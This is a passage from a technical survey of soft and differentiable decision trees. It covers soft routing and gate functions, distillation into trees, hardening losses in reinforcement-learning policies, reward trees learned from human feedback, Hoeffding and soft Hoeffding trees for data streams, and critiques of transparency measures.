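An ordinary decision tree uses hard routing, meaning that every node sends each case down exactly one branch and a single leaf supplies the prediction. Two nearly identical patients on either side of a threshold can therefore get quite different predictions. Hard routing also makes training difficult, because as a threshold moves, the training error stays the same until the threshold passes a case, then changes abruptly. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting all their parameters in small steps, needs an error that changes gradually. Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues (2020), in *The Tree Ensemble Layer*, give this as the reason most algorithms build trees greedily.

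Soft routing removes the jumps in a tree's predictions. Each node sends every case down both branches, in proportions that sum to one, and the prediction is a weighted average of the leaf outputs.

### A soft tree with four leaves

At each node $i$, a typical soft tree computes a weighted sum of the features, $t_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. A gate function $S$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This gate value, $g_i = S(t_i)$, is the share of the case that goes right, and the remaining $1-g_i$ goes left. The weight of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the leaf outputs $o_\ell$:

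$$P_\ell(x) = \prod_{i \in R(\ell)} g_i \prod_{i \in L(\ell)} (1-g_i), \qquad T(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\, o_\ell$$

Here $R(\ell)$ contains the nodes where the path to leaf $\ell$ turns right, and $L(\ell)$ contains the nodes where it turns left. The usual gate is the sigmoid, $S(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which equals 0.5 at $t=0$ and approaches 0 as $t$ decreases and 1 as $t$ increases.

Suppose a tree with invented weights predicts the length of stay for the same 74-year-old patient with three earlier admissions. Let $a = 0.4$ be the patient's age above 70, in decades, and $e = 1$ the number of earlier admissions above two.

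| Node | Weighted sum | Value | Share sent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | $0.5a + 0.8e$ | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Left child | $a - 0.4e$ | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| Right child | $1.5a + 1.4e$ | 2.0 | 0.881 |

The four leaves then contribute as follows:

| Leaf | Weight | Output (days) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.269 × 0.500 = 0.134 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Left, right | 0.269 × 0.500 = 0.134 | 4 | 0.54 |
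| Right, left | 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.087 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Right, right | 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644 | 9 | 5.80 |

The soft tree predicts about 7.0 days. With hard routing and the same weights, the patient would go right twice and the tree would predict 9 days.

### How sharp the gate is

The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so every case reaches every leaf, and the computation doubles with each extra level of depth. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a chip that forecasts low blood sugar and avoids this doubling by picking one branch at random at each node, with the gate value as the probability, and averaging the results of several such paths. More paths give a closer approximation but require more computation.

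Hazimeh and colleagues instead changed the gate. Their smooth-step function has a width parameter $\gamma$ and reaches 0 and 1 exactly:

$$S(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le -\gamma/2 \\ -\dfrac{2}{\gamma^3}t^3 + \dfrac{3}{2\gamma}t + \dfrac12 & -\gamma/2 \le t \le \gamma/2 \\ 1 & t \ge \gamma/2 \end{cases}$$

At $t = \gamma/4$, halfway between the centre and the upper edge, the three terms are $-1/32$, $3/8$ and $1/2$, which add up to 0.844. Outside the interval the node uses hard routing. Replacing the sigmoid with this gate in the hospital tree gives the following results for the same patient:

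| $\gamma$ | Root sends right | Right child sends right | Leaves reached | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.684 | 0.844 | 4 | 6.7 days |
| 4 | 0.844 | 1 | 3 | 8.1 days |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.0 days |

As the gate narrows, the prediction approaches that of the hard tree and then equals it. A patient whose weighted sum is exactly zero splits evenly between the two branches at any width, but fewer and fewer patients fall close enough to the boundary to split.

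The gate value depends only on $t/\gamma$, so doubling all the weights and biases has the same effect as halving $\gamma$. Training can therefore sharpen a tree without changing $\gamma$. To limit this, Hazimeh and colleagues standardised the inputs to the tree layer. In a tree with 1,024 leaves and $\gamma$ at or below 1, the average number of leaves each case reached fell quickly towards one during training. The gate cannot be arbitrarily narrow, because a node gets no gradient from cases outside the interval.

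Sigmoid gates have an equivalent setting, the temperature $T$, which divides the weighted sum. At $T=0.1$, the root of the hospital tree sends 99.995% of the patient to the right.

### From mixtures of experts to distilled trees

Jordan and Jacobs introduced this structure in 1994 as the hierarchical mixture of experts. They treated each case's leaf as a hidden variable, and their algorithm alternated between estimating the leaf assignments and updating the parameters. In 2012 İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın proposed the soft decision tree, which has the same architecture but grows node by node. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2012 paper with finding that a shallow soft tree can match a deep hard one.

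Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used soft trees to derive a more explainable model from a neural network. After training the network, they trained a tree on targets that combined the true labels with the network's predicted probabilities. This technique, called distillation, gives the tree information that the labels lack, for example that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8. The tree then makes predictions in place of the network rather than explaining the network's predictions.

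| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

Distillation closed about half of the gap on MNIST but only a sixth on the letters. Even on MNIST, the distilled tree misclassified about four times as many digits as the network. Breiman's single CART tree had an error of 12.4% on the letters, lower than that of either soft tree, probably because it could grow much larger. Frosst and Hinton limited the soft trees to a depth of 9.

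These accuracies come from a partly hardened tree. Frosst and Hinton trained it with soft routing but predicted from the single leaf with the largest weight. With a tree of depth 8, a reader can then explain a prediction from eight nodes. Each node's weights form an image, and a node near the bottom of a smaller tree responded to the two areas of ink that would turn a 3 into an 8. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then involve all 255 nodes.

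### Many-feature splits and fractional routing

Soft trees usually differ from ordinary ones in both their soft routing and their many-feature splits. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (Ibrahim, Behdin and Mazumder, 2024) describes soft trees in this combined form, as most papers do. However, either feature can occur without the other. An oblique tree has many-feature splits and hard routing, and some soft trees keep single-feature splits.

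İrsoy and Alpaydin (2014), in *Distributed Decision Trees*, tested three kinds of tree on 20 classification datasets. Averaging their results gives 79.6% accuracy for C4.5 (an ordinary greedy tree), 82.3% for a hard tree and 83.5% for a soft tree, the last two both with many-feature splits.

Most of the first gain comes from two datasets. On one, twonorm, C4.5 used 163 nodes to reach 83.0%, while many-feature splits reached 98.0% with three nodes. A slanted boundary, like the diagonal in the earlier staircase example, would explain this. Many-feature splits beat C4.5 on only 11 of the 20 datasets. The soft tree beat the hard many-feature tree on 14, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of soft routing, because the soft trees also had more nodes on average (41 against 16) and their nodes were all trained jointly.

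*Bayesian Regression Tree Ensembles that Adapt to Smoothness and Sparsity* (Linero and Yang, 2017) provides a cleaner test. Its soft trees keep single-feature splits, with the gate $S((x_j - C)/\tau)$ around a threshold $C$ on feature $j$. As the bandwidth $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the tree becomes hard. On ten regression datasets, an ensemble of 50 soft trees had about 9% less error on average than a similar ensemble of hard trees. Two thirds of that gain came from one dataset, tecator, and the soft trees were no better on three others.

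The gain from soft routing depends on whether the target changes smoothly. A hard tree can only produce steps, and even a sum of many hard trees gives a jagged curve. In *SoftBart*, Linero (2022) fitted hard and soft ensembles to a noisy sine curve, and the hard ensemble's squared error was 140% larger. Contrary to Linero and Yang's expectation, soft trees also did better on a target with a sudden jump, because each tree learns its own bandwidth and some stayed almost hard.

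The two changes also affect a tree's readability differently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives an example of an ordinary tree that approves a credit application if the customer has no personal loan, a balance of at least 10,354.5 and an age above 26.5. An applicant can check each condition separately and see which one failed. With many-feature splits, each condition would instead depend on a weighted sum of loan status, balance and age, so a higher balance could make up for a lower age. The applicant would still follow one path, but each step would be harder to interpret.

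With fractional routing and single-feature splits, each test remains easy to read, but no single path accounts for the prediction. Even when every gate on the main path sends 90% of the case along that path, the main leaf has a weight of only $0.9^8$, or 43%, after eight levels. Splits can also be intermediate. In the soft Hoeffding trees of Köbschall and colleagues, a routing weight, α, sets the balance between single-feature and many-feature tests.

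### The bridge-maintenance comparison

Bridge managers already use rules such as "repair below this condition score", so a policy in the form of a small tree would suit them. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) develops a way to learn such trees. Before applying the method to bridges, the paper compares four models on 10,000 artificial data points with two features and four classes separated by curved boundaries.

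| Model | Size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tree | at most 16 leaves | 57.10% |
| Oblique tree | at most 16 leaves | 59.75% |
| Soft tree | 64 leaves, 445 parameters | 90.35% |
| Neural network | 472 parameters | 97.80% |

The soft tree is about 31 points more accurate than the oblique tree, but it has four times as many leaves and a different training method. A second experiment shows how little of that gap depends on blending the leaves. Moayyedi and Yang "froze" trained soft trees by replacing each gate with a hard test on the same weighted sum, and each leaf's probabilities with its most likely class. They varied the temperature of the gates during training:

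| Temperature in training | Soft tree | Frozen tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

A frozen tree is an oblique tree with hard routing. The last frozen tree scored 32 points higher than the oblique tree in the first comparison, so a hard tree can be as accurate as a soft one on these data if it has enough leaves and a good training method. Soft routing was useful mainly during training, because it allowed gradient descent. Keeping the temperature at 1 throughout training left many cases divided between branches, and freezing the tree then lowered its score by 7 points. A temperature of 0.01 from the start made the gates too steep for the tree to learn well. Lowering the temperature gradually, which Moayyedi and Yang call annealing, avoided both problems.

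They then trained a soft tree to choose yearly maintenance for steel girders, with annealing and a penalty on large weights. After freezing and pruning, a single test remained. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of girder length in the best and second-best condition, the rule is to repair when

$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0$$

and to do lighter maintenance otherwise. When no part of the girders is in a worse condition than second-best, this means repairing if less than about 71% is in the best condition. In simulation, the rule's average lifetime cost was 1,594 units, against 1,577 for the full soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. A policy with one readable test was thus only 3.5% more expensive than the opaque one, at least under the simulation's assumptions about deterioration and prices.

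### When hardening loses more

Freezing keeps the weighted sums. Replacing them with single-feature tests as well can reduce accuracy much more than freezing alone.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. They trained soft trees as policies and converted them into hard trees with single-feature splits. They also trained hard trees of this kind directly, with a method they call SYMPOL. The table gives average rewards over 25 test runs, and higher is better:

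| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |

In CartPole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The soft tree achieved the same reward as the neural network, but the hardened tree, which is the version a person would read, achieved only about a quarter of it. A person who reads the hardened tree therefore learns little about why the soft one worked.

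The experiment changed the splits and the routing together, so it cannot show which caused the drop. In the bridge study, freezing caused almost no loss, which suggests that hard routing need not cause much loss if the gates are already sharp. However, that study used a classification task, where small changes in the output often do not change the chosen class. In control tasks, a slightly wrong action affects every later state.

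SYMPOL avoids the conversion. To make a prediction, it rounds each gate value to 0 or 1 and uses only one feature per node. To compute gradients, it ignores the rounding and treats the gate as smooth. The tree is hard throughout training, so a person reads the same policy that earned the reward. After pruning, these trees averaged about 50 nodes.

Direct training removed the loss from hardening, but a small single-feature tree can still score lower than a neural network. On LunarLander, which involves landing a spacecraft, SYMPOL scored −57 and the neural network 241. Marton and colleagues note that such trees may not suit environments that model physical relationships. The trees suit categorical environments better, and on one grid task with lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.953 and the network 0.760.

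### Reward trees

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, and a policy is then trained to maximise that reward. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used a soft tree as the reward function. They took the trained tree's output both as the average over all leaves and as the value of the single leaf with the largest weight, and only the single-leaf output can be traced to a few decisions.

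In one test, each square of a grid showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 9, which was the reward for that square. Policies trained on the tree's soft output earned 97.3% of the best possible return, close to the 97.7% earned with a neural network reward. Policies trained on the same tree's hard output earned 92.9%, so the loss of 4.4 points comes from using one leaf instead of all of them. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse on complex tasks. A hard tree has only one value per leaf, so a policy can improve slightly without any change in its reward, whereas a soft reward increases.

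The results on two Atari video games are less clear. In Breakout, the best average score was 83.5 with a soft reward and 51.5 with a hard one. In Beam Rider, the best averages were 237.2 and 189.4. However, the standard deviations were larger than the averages, and in one of the two Breakout set-ups the hard reward did better, with 50.0 against 20.2.

In CartPole the two outputs worked about equally well, and reading the tree revealed a serious fault. The preferences required the pole to stay upright and the cart to stay on a stretch of track, but in the training examples the pole usually fell long before the cart left that stretch. Plots of the gate values at the tree's three nodes showed that the tree relied mostly on the pole's angle and had learned no clear limit on the cart's position. Policies trained on this reward scored between 190 and 200 out of 200 from the usual starting point.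 When the cart started near the edge, they scored about 8, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 172. A neural network reward had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could detect it only by training and testing a policy.

The plots are the same for both outputs, so a reader could find this fault without hardening the tree. The hard output adds a short path for each reward, which helps only if the reader understands the nodes along it. On the ten-digit grid, with a tree of depth four, Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell exactly how the nodes routed the images.

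## One weight between single-feature and many-feature splits

Köbschall and colleagues designed the soft Hoeffding tree for data streams, in which examples such as card payments or sensor readings arrive one after another and cannot all be stored. The tree starts as a single leaf and grows as the data come in. Each node contains a readable test of one feature and a weighted sum of all the features, and the routing weight α sets how much the sum counts. The node is an ordinary single-feature split with hard routing at α = 0 and a many-feature split with soft routing at α = 1.

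### When a Hoeffding tree splits

The readable, single-feature part of the design comes from an algorithm in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000). CART and similar methods keep all the training data in memory and use the full set to choose each split. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* shows how many examples must reach a leaf before the algorithm can safely split it without waiting for the rest.

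Each leaf keeps running counts of feature values and classes. From these counts the algorithm scores every candidate feature with a measure $G$, such as information gain, which is higher when a split separates the classes better. It then compares the best feature with the second best and splits if the gap between their scores exceeds

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples seen at the leaf, $R$ is the range of $G$ (1 for information gain with two classes) and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of choosing the wrong feature. This threshold is the Hoeffding bound.

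Suppose a leaf predicts whether patients will return to hospital, the number of earlier admissions has a gain of 0.22, age has a gain of 0.12, and $\delta$ is 0.1%. After 300 examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.107, which is more than the gap of 0.10 between the gains, so the leaf does not split yet. After 400 examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.093 and the leaf splits on earlier admissions. By the formula, the split needs 346 examples. Domingos and Hulten give 380 for the same case, which fits a version of the bound with $\ln(2/\delta)$. Reducing $\delta$ a thousandfold only doubles the 346 examples needed.

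A leaf needs many examples to choose between nearly tied features, about 34,500 for a gap of 0.01, even though the choice hardly matters. Domingos and Hulten therefore added a tie threshold $\tau$. Once $\varepsilon$ falls below $\tau$, the leaf splits on whichever feature is ahead. With $\tau = 0.05$, that happens after about 1,400 examples. To save time, a leaf also checks for a split only at intervals. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) call this interval the grace period in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*.

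Domingos and Hulten also proved that the resulting tree is close to the one an algorithm with unlimited data would build by choosing the best feature at each node. If each choice of feature is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, an example that passes $i$ tests takes a different path with probability at most $i\delta$. When a fraction $q$ of the examples reaching any level stop at a leaf there, the average depth is $1/q$, so the expected share of examples that take a different path is at most $\delta/q$. With $q = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.0001\%$, the share is at most 0.01%.

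### Why the guarantee does not hold

The proof assumes that the source of the data never changes, but in many real streams it does. It also requires $G$ to behave like an average of one value per independent example, whereas information gain is a nonlinear function of the class proportions. Matuszyk, Krempl and Spiliopoulou showed in *Correcting the Usage of the Hoeffding Inequality in Stream Mining* that stream-tree algorithms violate the conditions of Hoeffding's inequality, and they proposed a corrected version. Other researchers replaced the inequality with McDiarmid's more general one.

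Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026) argue in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* that these repairs still fail, because each bound applies to a sample size fixed in advance. A Hoeffding tree checks repeatedly and splits at the first check that passes. If two features are equally good, the gap between their scores keeps fluctuating around zero. Each check has a small chance of wrongly favoring one feature, and with enough checks the chance of at least one such error can approach certainty.

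Their replacement asks whether a split predicts better than leaving the leaf alone. Both versions predict each new example before its label arrives, and $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the split version has the lower loss. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets a fraction $\beta_t$ of it on the split:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \beta_t \Delta_t)$$

The leaf splits when the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\delta$. If the split never has an expected advantage, the chance that this ever happens is at most $\delta$, however often the algorithm checks. If the split lowered the loss by 0.1 on every example and the gambler always bet half, wealth would grow by 5% per example and pass 1,000, the threshold for $\delta = 0.001$, after 142 examples. Amoukou and colleagues report that trees grown this way, alone or in forests, were substantially smaller and predicted better on changing streams.

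Köbschall and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of the Hoeffding bound and say they use the bound heuristically. Their accuracy results do not depend on its guarantee, since they measured accuracy directly. Readability is affected more, because a test chosen by chance stays in the tree and looks as authoritative to a reader as any other.

### The routing rule

When a leaf of a soft Hoeffding tree splits, the Hoeffding test supplies a feature $x_a$ and a threshold $\theta$, and the new node also receives a weight $w_i$ for every feature. The node then sends this share of each case to the left:

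$$P(\text{left}) = \alpha\, S(w \cdot x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[x_a < \theta]$$

The last factor is 1 if the case passes the readable test and 0 if it fails. $S$ is the smooth-step gate of Hazimeh and colleagues, which can reach exactly 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, the share sent left depends on the test and the gate as follows:

| Gate value $S$ | Test passed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
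| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A node might test whether a patient has had fewer than two earlier admissions. A patient with three fails the test, and if the gate value is 0.2, the node sends 6% of the case left and 94% right. If a patient passes the test and has the same gate value, the node sends 76% of the case left.

Gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights $w$ and the leaf outputs as new examples arrive, so the tree can follow changes in the data without growing. Gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold, because the readable test uses hard routing. The effect of a weight on the routing is also multiplied by α, so at α = 0.3 a node's weights get 30% of the gradient they would get with purely soft routing, all else being equal.

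### What the readable path accounts for

At each node, the branch chosen by the readable test receives at least $1-\alpha$ of the case. When $\alpha < 0.5$, this is more than half, so the weighted sum can never give the other branch a larger share. A reader might conclude that following the tests from the root leads to the leaf that matters most for the prediction.

That conclusion fails in deep trees, because the shares multiply. At α = 0.3 and depth 7, the leaf at the end of the readable path may have a weight of only $0.7^7$, about 8%. A leaf on the other side of the root can have far more. If the gate at the root opposes the test, 30% of the case goes the other way, and if all the gates on that side agree with their tests, the whole 30% arrives at one leaf. The following table gives these worst cases for a tree of depth 7:

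| α | Least weight of the readable leaf | Greatest weight of another leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 50% |

The readable path always ends at the heaviest leaf when α is at most about 0.2. That leaf is guaranteed to supply at least half the weight only when α is below about 0.09.

Actual trees may do much better. The readable leaf has all the weight if every gate on the path agrees fully with its test, and $0.85^7$, or 32%, if every gate is at 0.5. How often the gates agree with their tests depends on the data and on training, so a reader cannot tell from α alone how much the path explains. The readable leaf's weight is easy to compute for each prediction, and showing it next to the path would warn the reader when the path explains little.

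### Counting important features

In a plain soft tree, the count of important features per rule includes every feature with at least an average share of the weighted sum. For a soft Hoeffding tree, Köbschall and colleagues scale both parts of the rule by their routing weights. With $p$ features, feature $i$ counts through the weighted sum if

$$\alpha\,\frac{|w_i x_i|}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|} \ge \frac{1}{p},$$

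and the feature in the readable test counts if $1-\alpha \ge 1/p$.

With 10 features and α = 0.3, the tested feature always counts, since 0.7 is more than 0.1. Any other feature counts only if it makes up at least a third of the weighted sum. At most three features can meet this condition, so the count cannot exceed four. When α is below 0.1, even a feature that makes up the entire sum does not count, so the count is always one. These limits hold for any weights. In general, as long as the tested feature counts, the proportion of important features cannot exceed $\alpha + 1/p$, whereas in a plain soft tree it can reach 100%.

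Lowering α therefore improves the score even if the rest of the tree stays the same. Suppose a rule has 100 features and the products $w_i x_i$ follow a bell curve centred on zero. About 42 of them have at least the average magnitude, so the count for a plain soft tree would be about 42. With the same weights and α = 0.3, a product has to be at least 3.3 times the average magnitude to count, and fewer than one in a hundred are that large. Including the tested feature, the count is about two.

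Köbschall and colleagues compared one soft Hoeffding tree at α = 0.3 with one soft tree on 100,000 examples from each stream. The soft Hoeffding tree had fewer important features per rule on average, from which they infer that its explanations are shorter. The cap made a lower count almost certain before training. The reduction does reflect a real limit on the weighted sum, which can move only 30% of a case at α = 0.3. But reproducing a prediction exactly still requires all $p$ weights at every node the case reaches.

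Even the capped count can be large for streams with many features. The Epsilon stream has 2,000 features, so up to 601 of them could count in a single rule.

The formula also gives odd results when the tested feature stops counting as important. On the SEA stream, which has three features, this happens when $1-\alpha$ falls below 1/3, or α rises above 2/3. Suppose the three features have 60%, 30% and 10% of the weighted sum and the readable test uses the third. The first and third features count at α = 0.66, but only the first counts at α = 0.67. By this measure, the rule becomes twice as transparent, although the readable test has slightly less influence. In a sweep over α, Köbschall and colleagues saw the proportion of important features on SEA peak and then drop, and they attribute the drop to this cut-off. They saw similar drops on other streams at other values of α. With more features,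 the cut-off moves closer to α = 1.

Just above the cut-off, the count can even be zero. For example, if α = 0.7 and all three features have equal shares of the sum, each feature scores 0.23 and the test scores 0.30, so none reaches the required 0.33. A rule that relies on every feature would then get a perfect transparency score.

The count applies to a single rule, so it also leaves out how many rules a prediction involves. In a plain soft tree, a smooth-step gate at 0 or 1 sends the whole case down one branch, but in a soft Hoeffding tree at α = 0.3, a gate at 0 or 1 that disagrees with the readable test splits the case 70 to 30, and the reader has to follow both branches. A soft Hoeffding tree could therefore have fewer features per rule than a plain soft tree but more rules per prediction.

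### Results on 20 streams

Köbschall and colleagues compared soft Hoeffding trees with Hoeffding trees and soft trees on 20 classification streams. Eight were purely synthetic and four were large real datasets. For the other eight, they trained a generative network on a smaller dataset and used it to produce a million examples. They also added ten abrupt changes, and after each one a randomly chosen class made up about 75% of the examples.

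The researchers tested the models on each example before using it for training. For each kind of tree, they ran a pool of models with different settings, made each prediction with the model that had the lowest estimated loss, and trained half of the pool at each step. They shuffled the data for each of five runs and averaged the results. Since some Hoeffding trees grow very large, the researchers also tested a version limited to 127 internal nodes, the number in a complete tree of depth 7.

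The soft tree was clearly the most accurate. It had a lower cross-entropy than the soft Hoeffding tree on 19 of the 20 streams and a higher AUROC on 18. The soft Hoeffding tree's cross-entropy was 29.21% higher at the median, while the soft tree's AUROC was 2.88% higher. The AUROC difference looks small partly because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The soft Hoeffding tree loses a median of about 7% of the soft tree's AUROC advantage over guessing, and 30% on Covertype, a dataset of forest types.

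One of the soft tree's few losses is also doubtful. Its AUROC was 0.914 on one version of SEA, with a standard error of 0.076, but 0.999 on the other version, with almost no spread. One or two of the five runs on the first version probably failed.

The soft Hoeffding tree matched or beat both versions of the Hoeffding tree on 12 streams by cross-entropy and on 10 by AUROC. On each measure, seven of these were among the eight generated streams with abrupt changes in class frequency, and only one was a real dataset, Epsilon. The ordinary Hoeffding tree was better on both measures on the other three real datasets. Of the differences in cross-entropy that Köbschall and colleagues mark as statistically significant, five favor the soft Hoeffding tree and four favor the Hoeffding tree. For AUROC, the counts are reversed.

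On the two SEA streams, the better tree depends on whether the user needs probabilities or only a ranking. The Hoeffding tree ranked cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, slightly above the soft Hoeffding tree's 0.984. But the Hoeffding tree's cross-entropy was about 3.8, against 0.157 for the soft tree. Giving both classes a probability of 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.69, so the Hoeffding tree must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence.

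These results do not show how much accuracy is lost at any particular setting of α. The accuracy figures come from tuned pools, while the comparison of feature counts uses single trees at α = 0.3, so pairing them would not give a point on a frontier between accuracy and transparency. The sweep over α comes closer to giving a frontier because it measures AUROC and the proportion of important features together. However, the cap and the jump are built into that proportion, which is the sweep's measure of transparency.

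### Worse than both of its relatives

Since α runs from a single-feature test to a many-feature split, one might expect the accuracy of a soft Hoeffding tree to lie between those of a Hoeffding tree and a soft tree. On 12 of the 20 streams its AUROC does. On the other eight it is lower than both, including these six:

| Stream | Soft Hoeffding tree | Hoeffding tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
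| Covertype | 0.790 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Kdd99 | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| RBF, slower change | 0.628 | 0.660 | 0.884 |
| RBF, faster change | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.557 |
| Agrawal, first version | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Agrawal, second version | 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.882 |

The routing rule allows this result. Averaging the *predictions* of a hard and a soft tree would be safe in one respect, because the cross-entropy of the average can never exceed the weighted average of their two cross-entropies. A soft Hoeffding tree averages the *routing* at each node instead, and the shares multiply. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the shares that the readable tests alone would send along a path of two nodes, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the shares from the gates alone. At α = 0.3, the weight of the leaf is

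$$(0.3s_1 + 0.7h_1)(0.3s_2 + 0.7h_2) = 0.09\,s_1s_2 + 0.49\,h_1h_2 + 0.21\,(s_1h_2 + h_1s_2).$$

The last term appears in neither parent tree, and its coefficients add up to 42% of the total. At depth 7, the purely hard term has a coefficient of 8% and the purely soft term 0.02%, so terms that mix the two make up almost 92%. Training can adapt the weights to this, but the combined tree's accuracy is not guaranteed to fall between those of its parents.

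The large gap on Covertype is far outside the standard errors and could have several more specific causes. A limit on size does not explain it, because the Hoeffding tree with at most 127 internal nodes still reached 0.900.

Köbschall and colleagues point to late training as a possible cause. A soft tree has all its weights from the start, whereas a soft Hoeffding tree adds new, untrained weights at each split. This could explain why the soft Hoeffding tree performs worse than the soft tree. It could also partly explain why it performs worse than the Hoeffding tree, since gates that are not yet usefully trained still send part of each case away from the branch that the test selects.

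The trees also differ in their leaves. Hoeffding trees can use a naive Bayes classifier in each leaf, which combines all the features by treating them as independent within each class, and Köbschall and colleagues included this option in their tuning. Assis and colleagues say that such leaves helped establish Hoeffding trees' reputation for accuracy, particularly early in a stream when the tree is still small. Part of the Hoeffding tree's lead on Covertype may therefore come from its leaves rather than from α. But the leaves cannot be the whole explanation, because the soft tree scored 0.915 without naive Bayes.

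Running the same tree on Covertype with α = 0, so that the gates have no effect, would help to separate these causes. A score near 0.90 would suggest that the blended routing is the cause, while a score still near 0.79 would suggest the leaves or the way the tree grows.

The readable tests themselves probably cause the poor result on the slower RBF stream. The stream's classes form clusters that drift through the feature space, and the Hoeffding tree also did poorly there, with 0.660 against 0.884 for the soft tree. A soft Hoeffding tree keeps each test as it was when the node split. If the clusters move and a test becomes misleading, at α = 0.3 the test still sends at least 70% of every case down the branch it selects, so the gate cannot send most of the case down the other branch.

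Köbschall and colleagues suggest revising the tests as more data arrive. Manapragada, Webb and Salehi had already introduced such a tree in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree*. It splits as soon as the best feature is clearly better than no split, then periodically checks whether another feature would now be better and replaces the old test if so. Revision should help on streams like RBF, but a reader who had learned the tree's tests would have to relearn some of them.

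### Later versions

*Adaptive Differentiable Trees for Transparent Learning on Data Streams* (Köbschall, Hartung and Kramer, 2025), a journal article, extends the method. It adds a measure of feature importance based on the decision rules, a visualisation of how the tree reaches a prediction, and a comparison of performance per unit of complexity. It also adds a stronger competitor, the Hoeffding adaptive tree. On 20 streams, the article reports that soft Hoeffding trees outperform Hoeffding trees on AUROC and are competitive with Hoeffding adaptive trees and soft trees. This is more favourable to soft Hoeffding trees than the 2024 result, in which the soft tree won on 18 of 20 streams.

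In a Zurich talk the same year, *Balancing Prediction Performance, Transparency and Energy Consumption in Machine Learning Models*, Köbschall (2025) presented the trees alongside HEROS, a related method that trades accuracy against energy use. HEROS keeps a varied pool of models with preset configurations and trains only some of them at each step, favouring models that use little energy and whose accuracy is close to the best.

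The 2024 paper calls transparency hard to quantify and proposes a user study as the next step. The 2025 article's abstract presents the visualisation as an aid to users but mentions no experiment with them. Such an experiment could ask people to predict the output for new cases from trees built at several values of α. If they predicted more accurately at α = 0.3 than at α = 1, that would be evidence, beyond the calculation itself, that the feature count is a useful measure of transparency.

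## Penalties and limits in models for tabular data

The routing weight α applies to a tree that grows on a data stream. Several kinds of model for ordinary tabular data, meaning a fixed table with one row per case and one column per feature, also have an adjustable parameter. This parameter is a penalty in some models and a hard limit in others.

| Model | Parameter | Strict end | Loose end |
|---|---|---|---|
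| Additive model with experts | penalty on interactions | one curve per feature | each contribution depends on all features |
| Optimal sparse tree | cost per leaf | a single leaf | the largest useful tree within the depth limit |
| Nearest-neighbour model | number of training cases used | one case | all cases |
| Hybrid rule model | share of cases that rules decide | all cases | no cases |

### From single curves to interactions

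An additive model can represent interactions if it also includes functions of two features:

$$\hat y = c + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

With the eight features of the California house-price data, the full model has 8 curves and 28 two-feature surfaces. With 90 features, it has 90 curves and 4,005 surfaces. An analyst can leave out most of the pairs, but can't include a pair only partly.

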